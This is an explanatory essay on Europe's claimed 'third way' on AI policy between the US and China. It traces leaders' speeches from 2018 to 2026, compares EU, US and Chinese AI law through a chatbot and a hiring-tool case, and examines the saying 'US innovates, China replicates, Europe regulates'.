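# Europe's claimed "third way" on AI between the United States and China

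## What have Macron and EU officials meant by a "third way" on AI?

Since 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and several leaders of the European Union have argued that Europe should follow its own path on artificial intelligence, distinct from an American model in which private companies decide and a Chinese one in which the state does. Journalists usually call this the "third way", while the politicians have mostly spoken of "a new way forward", "Europe's way" or a European "model". Critics often reply that the US innovates, China replicates and Europe regulates. The argument has changed over the years. At first it was that elected governments should write rules for the technology. In 2024 it became a call to combine public and private innovation, and from 2025 it leaned towards a demand that Europe be able to do without American or Chinese products.

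The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the draft and must both agree to it. The European Council is a separate body of heads of state and government that sets political direction but does not pass laws. The AI Act, a regulation adopted through this process in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. It also adds rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

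The terms "trustworthy AI" and "human-centric AI" recur in the Commission's documents from the years before the Act. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines that defined AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. They expanded this definition into seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. "Human-centric AI" is defined more loosely. In a policy paper from the same month, the Commission described AI as a tool that should serve people and increase their well-being, not as an end in itself. In a February 2020 white paper, it suggested binding law for high-risk uses, partly on the theory that people and firms adopt a technology sooner when they trust it. Much of the third way rests on that theory, because if it holds, Europe can have both strict rules and a strong industry.

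### Rules written by elected governments, 2018 to 2023

Macron set out the contrast early, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the editor of the American magazine WIRED. Collège de France (2018) had announced a summit on France's national AI strategy for 29 March 2018. Macron told Thompson that he had announced the opening of French data "this afternoon", which suggests that the interview took place on the day of the summit. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) covered the interview on 31 March.

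*Macron on AI*, a Memex blog post, quotes the core of Macron's argument at length. Macron said that the private sector drives AI entirely in the US, and that companies there make "private choices that deal with collective values". In China, he said, companies gather data on a large scale, "driven by a government" that does not share Europe's principles. He argued that Europeans have different collective preferences, above all on privacy, and that a society must take part in the AI revolution to keep its preferences, because taking part is "the condition of having a say" in the rules. Industrial ambition was therefore part of the claim from the start, as a means to regulatory influence.

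His example was medical data. The records that let doctors predict an illness would also let an insurer pick its customers, and at that point, he said, a huge opportunity becomes a huge risk. He also complained that the large American platforms were becoming too big to govern. He wanted them to set up legal entities in Europe under European rules, and added that without such a discussion, and without regulating them, he would no longer be sovereign. Dependence, which later became the main concern, already worried him in 2018, but he was concerned more with whether foreign companies would obey French law than with whether France could buy or build good models of its own.

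In November of that year Macron opened the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, at UNESCO in Paris. His speech there is the one that commentators on the third way tend to cite, but most of it concerned internet issues such as hate speech, cyberattacks, copyright and digital taxes. Only a short passage near the end covered AI. The English text, Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018* (2018), consists of live captions, which the organisers do not regard as an authoritative record.

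Macron rejected a "false alternative" between total self-regulation and an internet of closed silos under authoritarian surveillance, which the captions render as "Californian cyberspace and Chinese cyberspace". He objected that nobody had elected the companies in charge of the Californian kind, and he called self-regulation "not Democratic". He spoke of the Chinese kind with diplomatic respect but said Europeans had different preferences on personal freedom. He wanted "a new way forward" in which states, civil society and companies introduce regulation together. As an example, he said that from early 2019 Facebook would host a delegation of French regulators, who would work out with the company's specialists how to fight hate speech. He also defended the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since May 2018, saying it had built trust instead of stifling innovation.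 He said Europe accounted for 10 percent of global investment in AI, which he considered far too little.

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, made the claim most concisely in his speech *The Digital in a fractious world*, at a conference of the Financial Times and ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators. He gave it in the last days of September 2020, judging by his mention of a European Council meeting "this week", which took place on 1 and 2 October. He placed "an attractive and human-centred model" between an American model of "business above all" and an authoritarian Chinese model of state control. He called it "Europe's way", a phrase from the speech's title, which he admitted he had not chosen. Like Macron in 2018, he was speaking about digital technology as a whole, including AI, and he used the same example of insurers selecting clients based on personal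 data.

Michel went further than Macron on one point, saying that European values would not constrain business and that "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give European companies a competitive edge worldwide. He also expected European standards to influence other countries, and counted the EU's regulatory power among its key advantages in shaping global norms. He offered all this as a "deep conviction", without supporting figures. He did give figures for industry, saying that Europe made 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and microprocessors and needed to reach 20 percent.

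Members of the Commission argued along similar lines when they promoted the AI Act. Before she took office as Commission president in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days, but the Commission published the white paper instead. Presenting the draft law in April 2021, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said that on AI, trust is "a must, not a nice to have". Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called the political agreement on the law in December 2023 a launchpad for European start-ups to lead the global race. Vestager's remark about citizens and Breton's about companies both depend on the theory that trust in AI leads to its adoption.

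### France against the draft law, autumn 2023

France, the government most attached to the third way, had spent weeks trying to weaken the law by the time of that agreement. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large models that the Act now covers as general-purpose AI models. They opposed binding rules for the models themselves and argued that the law should govern how the models are used. They wanted developers to commit to codes of conduct and publish technical descriptions of their models, with no sanctions at first, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation".

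There is a reasonable case for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and the Commission's 2021 draft had largely taken that approach. But the joint paper is hard to reconcile with Macron's speech at UNESCO. In 2018 he had objected to self-regulation because unelected companies would make decisions that belong to citizens, yet in 2023 his government proposed a form of it for the most powerful AI models on the market. By then France had a developer of such models, Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring.

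The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable. On 11 December, a few days after the deal, Macron complained about it in Toulouse, saying that Europe could decide to regulate faster and harder than its competitors but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Critics of the third way make a similar argument. France nevertheless approved the final text with the other member states in 2024.

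### A mix of public and private innovation: Novi Sad, August 2024

Four weeks after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, Macron spoke at an AI forum in Novi Sad, Serbia, where he drew a different contrast with the US and China. According to an AFP report that European Newsroom (2024) published in machine translation from French, he said that Europeans were "a bit behind" and that the Chinese and the Americans were investing much more. He described the Chinese model as "totally controlled by the government" and the American one as "totally private innovation". He said Europe needed "a very specific, mixed, public-private innovation model", which he summed up as science, standards and solutions.

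The label "third way" comes partly from coverage of this speech, rather than from Macron's words in it. In Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron warns Europe must “catch up” in field of artificial intelligence*, the phrase appears in the reporter's own sentence, next to quotations from Macron. Morucci (2024), in *Macron calls for a more competitive European path for artificial intelligence*, also used the phrase to paraphrase him, and added that Macron thought the EU had made progress on regulation with the AI Act and now had to invest.

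Macron contrasted Europe with the United States and China both times, but on different grounds. In 2018 he complained that in America, companies settle questions of common values. In Novi Sad he focused on who innovates and who pays for it, and only one of his three words, "standards", referred to regulation. The newer version also distinguishes Europe less well, because all three powers mix public and private innovation. American federal agencies have paid for AI research since the 1960s, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, are private companies. Calling Europe's approach "mixed" is therefore uninformative without the proportions, which Macron's reported remarks did not specify.

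### Independence from both powers: Paris, February 2025

France held its own AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. Commentators most often connect this event with a third way in the sense of independence. The EU calls this technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to build or choose key technology without depending on a foreign power. The official text of Macron's address on the first evening does not contain the phrase "third way". In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) spoke in French of going faster "in the service of a model that is ours", by which he meant copyright, human creativity and the protection of children. He presented AI in the service of humanity as a belief he shared with Modi.

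Macron pushed for independence when he spoke about procurement, urging European companies to "buy European" while assuring his audience that he had nothing against American or Asian products. He said Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a good domestic solution when they have one, and Europeans should do the same. In the same speech he promised to work with the US, China and India in an open world, and to seek American and Asian partners for making chips in France. The investment he was proudest of, €109 billion in France, was private money, "foreign and French". Most of it was meant for computing capacity, and he promoted France's nuclear electricity for this purpose with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". A foreign-owned data centre on French soil gives France jobs and some legal control, but not independence in the strict sense. Macron was really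 arguing for a wider choice of partners.

He also promised to "simplify our regulations" and to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He wanted to speed up authorisations, clinical trials and permits for data centres, for example, the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame after the fire, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. He did not mention the AI Act. The next day von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe and promised less red tape. She described a distinctly European kind of AI that would draw on industrial data, cooperation and open source. In November 2025 the Commission extended the promise of simplification to the AI Act when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law.

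The US vice-president, JD Vance, replied in the same hall on 11 February. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and named European digital laws among the burdens on American companies. He also told the other governments that they would lose their independence if they partnered with authoritarian regimes. The US and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while France, India and China signed it. The declaration was not binding, so the signatures are weak evidence of where any government stands, but they do not suggest that Europe was equally distant from the two powers.

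Officials have since made sovereignty a central theme. Henna Virkkunen, who has held the Commission's technology portfolio since December 2024, is executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". She presented the Commission's AI plan of April 2025 as a way to make Europe more competitive, secure and sovereign. In June 2026 Macron told VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that Europeans should "prefer European tech" and support open source, or else become consumers of technology made by others. Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, wrote that the speech came at the end of a week in which Europe had lost access to Claude Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Lellouche asked whether Europe should go as far as reserving its markets for Mistral and other alternatives.

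### The industrial projects of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the Sommet des Tech Creators at the Élysée, the French president's palace (Élysée, 2026). *Intelligence artificielle* (Yehaiten, 2026) lists the eight companies behind it: Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML plan to build European computing capacity for advanced models. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large centres for chip design, and Airbus and Mistral want to use AI in designing, certifying and producing low-emission aircraft. Some 80 companies also presented about thirty further projects worth more than €3 billion. "We can win this race and we want to win it," Macron said (Le Figaro, cited in Yehaiten, 2026). Von der Leyen also spoke, and asked for investment to go where Europe depends most on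 foreign technology.

The presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP between 2030 and 2035, a little under 1 percent of the EU's present output. A report on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术消费者* (2026), notes that the presidency did not explain how it arrived at the number. The same report describes the summit as an attempt to counter critics' view of the EU as a body that only regulates. The title of the participants' joint statement, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), reflects that aim, and according to 凤凰网 its signatories warned that Europe's position in manufacturing, robotics, aerospace and other industries was at risk.

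One project launched that day fits the "mixed" model of Novi Sad better than anything before it. Seven governments (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory that is to publish its work as open science. In Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders argue that some research takes too long for venture capital and needs more computing power than a university has. The laboratory is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, and the participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to roughly 11,400 AI chips running day and night. The Élysée names two private partners, Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket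 chain Lidl, and AMD, an American chipmaker, so even this laboratory for "sovereign" research starts with American help.

Macron returned to the Grand Palais on 3 December for a conference on AI adoption. In the passages that 凤凰网 translated, he said Europe had no choice but to compete, since otherwise it would merely consume American or Chinese technology. He said Europeans had to innovate, found companies and use their own AI products and platforms, and that those who adopted AI quickly would do well in the future economy. As in 2018, he contrasted Europe with the US and China, but he now presented them as suppliers on whom Europe should depend less and hardly mentioned their values. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he called for more public and private investment and warned companies against replacing their junior employees with language models.

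## Does European AI law lie between American and Chinese law?

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, develops at book length the contrast that Macron and Michel drew briefly between the American and Chinese models. In *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), a Groupe d’études géopolitiques interview about the book, she calls the American model market-driven because it trusts companies to innovate and gives government a small role. She calls China's model state-driven because the government promotes its technology industry and also uses it for censorship and surveillance. She describes the European model as rights-driven because governments step in to protect individual rights and democratic institutions and to spread the gains fairly.

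Bradford is more careful than the politicians. She says that no model is pure, that the American one never was, and that Chinese technology firms grew partly on American venture capital. In her account, the three models differ in how they tend to resolve conflicts between markets, state power and individual rights. She treats Europe's model as a distinct third option, not a midpoint between the other two, though she does describe Britain as taking a middle path between the US and the EU. Whether European law lies between American and Chinese law is a separate question, and the law has changed a good deal since she gave the interview.

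### The EU: one general law, partly in force

The AI Act is a single statute for all 27 member states. It bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's online summary, *AI Act*. They include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

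The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For most of the listed uses, they certify their own compliance, so they need no regulator's permission. Lighter transparency duties have applied since August 2026. Developers must design chatbots to inform people that they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic images, sound and text so that software can detect them. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

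General-purpose models have had their own rules since August 2025. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has had the power to fine these companies since August 2026.

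The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as searching for a missing person or responding to a terrorist threat, but the Act does not apply to an intelligence service that uses the same software purely for national security. Bradford notes that France, after its experience of terrorism, favours security exceptions more than Germany does.

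The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Standards matter because a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by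 October 2026.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. That is about right for hiring software, since the main duties survive and arrive sixteen months later. It is less true of industrial machinery, which moved out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's separate machinery law. The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and softened the duty to train staff in AI, but it added the ninth ban and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, wider powers over chatbots. Overall, Europe has loosened and delayed its law but kept the design.

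### The United States: no general federal law, and a fight over the states

Congress has passed no general law on AI, though in May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Otherwise, the Republican-led Congress mostly promoted the industry and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. People often call this approach laissez-faire, meaning that government leaves an industry to private decisions and makes little binding law for it. The term fits federal AI legislation, but older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product liability also apply to AI.

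Several states have gone further. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law regulated high-risk systems in a way that the National Law Review (2026) compares to the AI Act, but in May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a narrower replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts. It keeps, and in places strengthens, the duty to tell people about automated decisions. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the first law, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could also delay the second, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

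President Trump wants a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws, but Congress has repeatedly declined to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That December the House majority leader signalled that an attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill had also failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework, as quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration has told federal agencies to challenge state rules and has put pressure on Republicans in states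 such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

During 2026, proposals in Congress began to offer federal duties in exchange for pre-empting state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators had not yet published a text. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and plan bills on independent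 testing and liability, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules and can veto the bills.

The US government has been far less hands-off about hardware. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have promised to investigate a dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which partly concerns export controls. By restricting chip sales and buying shares in a chipmaker, the US government is doing some of what Bradford calls state-driven.

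### China: binding rules, one technology at a time

China has no general AI law either, although the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, has worked with other ministries on separate sets of binding rules. The first set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. It lets users switch off personalised recommendations and bans platforms from using algorithms to overcharge particular customers. Services able to sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.

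Rules on synthetic content followed in January 2023. Anyone who offers a tool for altering people's faces or voices must prompt users to get those people's consent. The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services open to the public in mainland China. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, respect privacy, and keep output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

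China therefore had binding rules for chatbots a year before the AI Act entered into force. Many of these rules protect consumers in ways familiar to Europeans. Bradford says that the Chinese government takes consumer protection seriously and modelled its data protection law on the GDPR, but with exceptions for state surveillance. The generative AI measures also exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use a system without offering it to the public, so a Chinese firm has fewer formal duties when it builds a very capable model for its own use than when it launches a modest chatbot.

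### A public chatbot under the three systems

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before it launches a chatbot built on its own large model. The regulator had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025. Under the national technical standard, companies should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list it must not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list it should answer. The second limit discourages companies from avoiding risk by making the chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics or history.

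In the EU, the company can launch the chatbot without prior approval. It must tell users that the chatbot is a machine, mark its output as AI-generated and meet the duties for general-purpose models. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also notify the Commission and keep assessing the model's risks. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises a chatbot whose maker also built the model. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and impose fines.

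An American company needs no federal permit and has no general federal duty to test the model. California requires the safety documents described above if the model is large enough. Another Californian law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Much of the remaining pressure comes from lawsuits filed after something has gone wrong. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

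European AI law lies between American and Chinese law in how it is enforced. China checks AI before release, Europe sets duties and punishes breaches, and the United States relies mostly on state law and the courts. But if Congress passed the Senate negotiators' bill, the US government could block a dangerous model before release. The AI Act has no equivalent power, so Europe would become the most permissive of the three on that point.

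### A tool that screens job applicants

From December 2027, the AI Act will treat hiring software as high-risk, with all the duties that follow. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. The amended Act exempts most systems already on the market by then unless their developers significantly change the design, which gives vendors some reason to launch early. Until then, applicants rely mainly on the ban on emotion recognition at work and on the GDPR, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone and lets people ask for a human to step in.

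China has a rule similar to the GDPR's. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse such a decision if software alone made it. A company that automates these decisions must assess their impact in advance. It does not have to register a screening tool as it would a public chatbot, because the registration rule covers services that could influence public opinion.

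In the United States, the rules on automated hiring tools depend on where the job is. New York City requires employers that use them to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. From January 2027, unless the courts intervene, Colorado employers must give notice before using one, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, so applicants cannot sue under it. Elsewhere, applicants can sue under ordinary discrimination law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together against Workday, a maker of hiring software, over claims that its tools had screened them out because of their age.

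For automated hiring tools, European law will be at one end of the range once the EU's high-risk rules apply. On paper, Chinese law is the closest to it, and American law is the outlier. The gap between Europe and the United States is narrower for now. For most of 2027, Colorado will have a law in force specifically on automated hiring decisions, while the EU's equivalent rules will not yet apply.

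### What "between" measures

The two examples give different answers because "between" can refer to several scales. Europe is at one end of the scale for binding law written for AI because it alone has a general statute, though China has had detailed rules for longer and American states keep adding theirs. Europe is between China and the United States in how much control the law imposes before release, at least for chatbots.

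Bradford's scheme uses a third scale, who is protected from whom, which doesn't place the three systems along a line. Chinese law protects consumers from companies, and it protects the state from what chatbots might tell consumers. The AI Act protects people from companies and, within limits, from public authorities, which is why it bans social scoring and some forms of predictive policing. American law gives more weight to protecting people and companies from the government, through the constitution and the courts, and leaves much of the protection from companies to the states. Macron's 2018 contrast was also about who is protected from whom, and it holds up better than the idea of Europe as a midpoint, although Europe's protection from the state does not extend to national security.

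### "Human-centric" and "people-centred"

The EU's preferred terms distinguish it less clearly from China. The policy analyst Sabine Muscat argues in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach* that European officials struggle to explain how "human-centric" differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. Officials in Brussels avoid the Chinese phrase, which many associate with putting collective economic progress above individual civil and political rights. Yet the first chapter of the EU's declaration on digital rights is about putting people at the centre of the digital transformation. Muscat still thinks the difference has substance, and she wants the EU to show partner countries that its approach offers both development and political rights.

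Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 experts behind the 2019 ethics guidelines, was a harsher critic. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that April, he called the process "ethics washing", meaning that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay or replace binding law. His job had been to help draft red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. He wrote that industry representatives objected, and that the final text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. He also called "trustworthy AI" nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

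The AI Act has since addressed part of his criticism. It bans social scoring, previously treated as a concern, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so the guidelines did not replace legislation. The Act still does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

The best reply to both critics is that slogans matter less than whether people can enforce the rights behind them. Under the AI Act, a person can complain to a regulator, and a company fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Chinese citizens can also sue companies over personal data, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. So although the two data protection laws have similar wording,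 China's gives people much less protection against the state.

That reply distinguishes Europe from China but not from the United States, whose courts are also independent. Europe and the United States differ in which rights people can enforce in court, and several rights promised by the AI Act, including a job applicant's right to an explanation, have no practical effect before December 2027.

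## Where does "the US innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates" come from, and is it accurate?

Critics of the third way often respond that "the US innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates." Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase. Writers introduce it as "a saying" or "an old saying" and credit no one. *Beyond Overinvestment in Large Language Models*, an undated article from the Italian think tank Vision, says its origin is unclear and that it circulated for years in American universities, but gives no example.

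The line dates back at least to the beginning of 2024. On 2 February that year, a blog post, Thingfinder's *America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates* (2024), reproduced part of Greg Ip's Wall Street Journal column "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place". Ip put the line in quotation marks and wrote that it had never before "so aptly captured each region's comparative advantage". That remark makes sense only if readers already know the line, so it must be older than the column. Earlier uses may well exist in print, in English or another language.

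Jokes with this structure are older than the saying itself. The James T. Callow Folklore Archive at the University of Detroit Mercy holds an undated proverb from Detroit in which the Russians follow each American invention with their own within a week, and the Japanese then bring out a cheaper version. Nothing links the proverb to the present saying, but it already casts Americans as the inventors and gives Japan roughly the role that China has now.

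### How the retort became attached to AI

Ip wrote a few weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and he used the line to sum up how Europe was losing to the US on AI and to China on electric vehicles. His own example fits "China replicates" badly, since a country that beats Europe at electric cars is doing more than replicating.

Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Spain, made that objection openly a few months later in *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula* (Dans, 2024). In his version of the saying, America "invents" and China "copies". He said little of that was still true, because China had become a leader in fields from energy to AI, but he thought Europe had not changed. He complained that Apple would withhold the AI features of its new iPhone software from European customers (it released them in the EU the following spring) and that Tesla's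 driver assistance did far less in Europe than in America.

The saying appeared in the International Monetary Fund's magazine in June 2025. Merli (2025), in *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up*, attributed it to "critics" and named the AI Act as their main example, then argued that the reality was more nuanced. Florent Ménégaux, the chief executive of Michelin, quoted a version without China, "America innovates, Europe regulates", in *In support of European regulation compatible with growth* (Ménégaux, 2025). He called it unfair but a useful warning. He was not writing about AI, and his main example was the EU's deforestation law, which requires Michelin to supply the coordinates of millions of small rubber plots.

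The verb used for China varies most. In different versions, China "replicates", "copies" or "imitates", and the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) quotes one in which it "manufactures". That verb doesn't imply copying, since a country can manufacture its own inventions. Some critics of Europe no longer describe China as a follower at all. An op-ed from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance alongside Google and Amazon as platforms that the US and China produced while Europe produced regulation.

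Those who endorse the saying mostly care about the claim that Europe regulates. The Austrian economist Barbara Kolm used the whole saying as a title, but *America Innovates, China Replicates, Europe Regulates* is chiefly about bureaucracy and what it costs Europe's smaller firms. Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir, made the same point without using the saying in July 2026, when he called Europe a "template for what doesn't work" (ChinaTechNews, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp warns US not to copy Europe's AI regulations*, 2026). He was not a neutral judge, since he also complained that Europe was trying to keep companies like his out.

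Critics who quote the line reject it for different reasons. Merli points to successful European companies. Ara proudly accepts that Europe regulates, arguing that its prosperity depends on subjecting markets to rules. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, an account of American state lawmakers' visit to Paris and Brussels, emphasises that legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have to weigh rapid deployment against safeguards.

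### How far ahead is the United States?

The saying is false if taken literally, because the US, China and Europe all invent, copy and regulate AI. It can only be true as a statement about their relative strengths, and in that sense the first part, that the US innovates, is largely accurate.

The strongest public models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one scale, reported in November that Fable 5.2 had set a record, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. American companies also design most AI chips. A commentator quoted in a TribLive column calls Nvidia "the only arms dealer" in the AI war.

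Counts of notable models give a similar ranking, but the figures are getting old. For 2024, Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. *Understanding the Global AI Risk-Reward Ratio*, from BBB National Programs, repeats these figures. A model can count as notable for setting a benchmark record, being widely cited or being widely used, among other reasons. The count therefore gives some indication of influence, but it gives a modest advance the same weight as a great one.

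The gap in private investment is wider. Using Stanford's data, Vision puts American private investment in AI between 2013 and 2023 at nearly $350 billion, about three times China's, which was about three times that of the 27 EU countries. Stanford's next report put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of twelve to one. These figures cover investment in AI companies but exclude public research budgets and what companies like Google spend on their own laboratories, so they understate total spending on AI in both countries and are a poor guide to how much the Chinese state contributes.

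Market values exaggerate the difference further. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, about $21 billion, according to *'U.S. invents, China scales' no longer explains the tech race* (Ganglani, 2026). Anthropic was therefore worth about 65 times as much, though the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. At a conference in Macau that day, Mehran Gul, who wrote *The New Geography of Innovation*, said such gaps arise because American companies attract investors from around the world, whereas Chinese companies raise most of their money at home. He is right that valuations are a poor measure of inventiveness. But capital also pays for computing power and researchers, so the American advantage in funding helps produce the technical lead.

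Some of the innovation credited to the US is also research done there that foreign companies pay for. Gros, Molteni and Presidente (2026), in *The Laboratory of The World?*, compared where multinationals finance their research and development with where they carry it out, and found that the US has consistently been better than the EU at attracting and keeping this work.

### Does China replicate?

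China has copied, as other countries did while they were catching up. An account from Bowdoin College describes a time when Europeans were sure that Americans would never get beyond blindly copying British and French culture. Aghion (2025), in *US, Europe, Chine*, a lecture at the Collège de France, attributes Europe's rapid growth after the Second World War to catching up and to innovation by imitation.

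Many in the West expected China to remain an imitator. In 2023 DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, set out their reasons, including that creativity needs political freedom and that inventors need courts to protect their intellectual property. These are serious arguments, but China's AI research is evidence against them.

Gul cites *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), one of the most cited papers in AI, against the notion that only Americans go "from zero to one". Its four Chinese authors, working in Beijing, found a simple way to make neural networks with many layers easier to train. They let the signal skip past a layer, so that each layer only had to learn a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. This allowed much deeper networks, and today's large language models still use such connections. The example is slightly awkward because the four worked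 for an American company, at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

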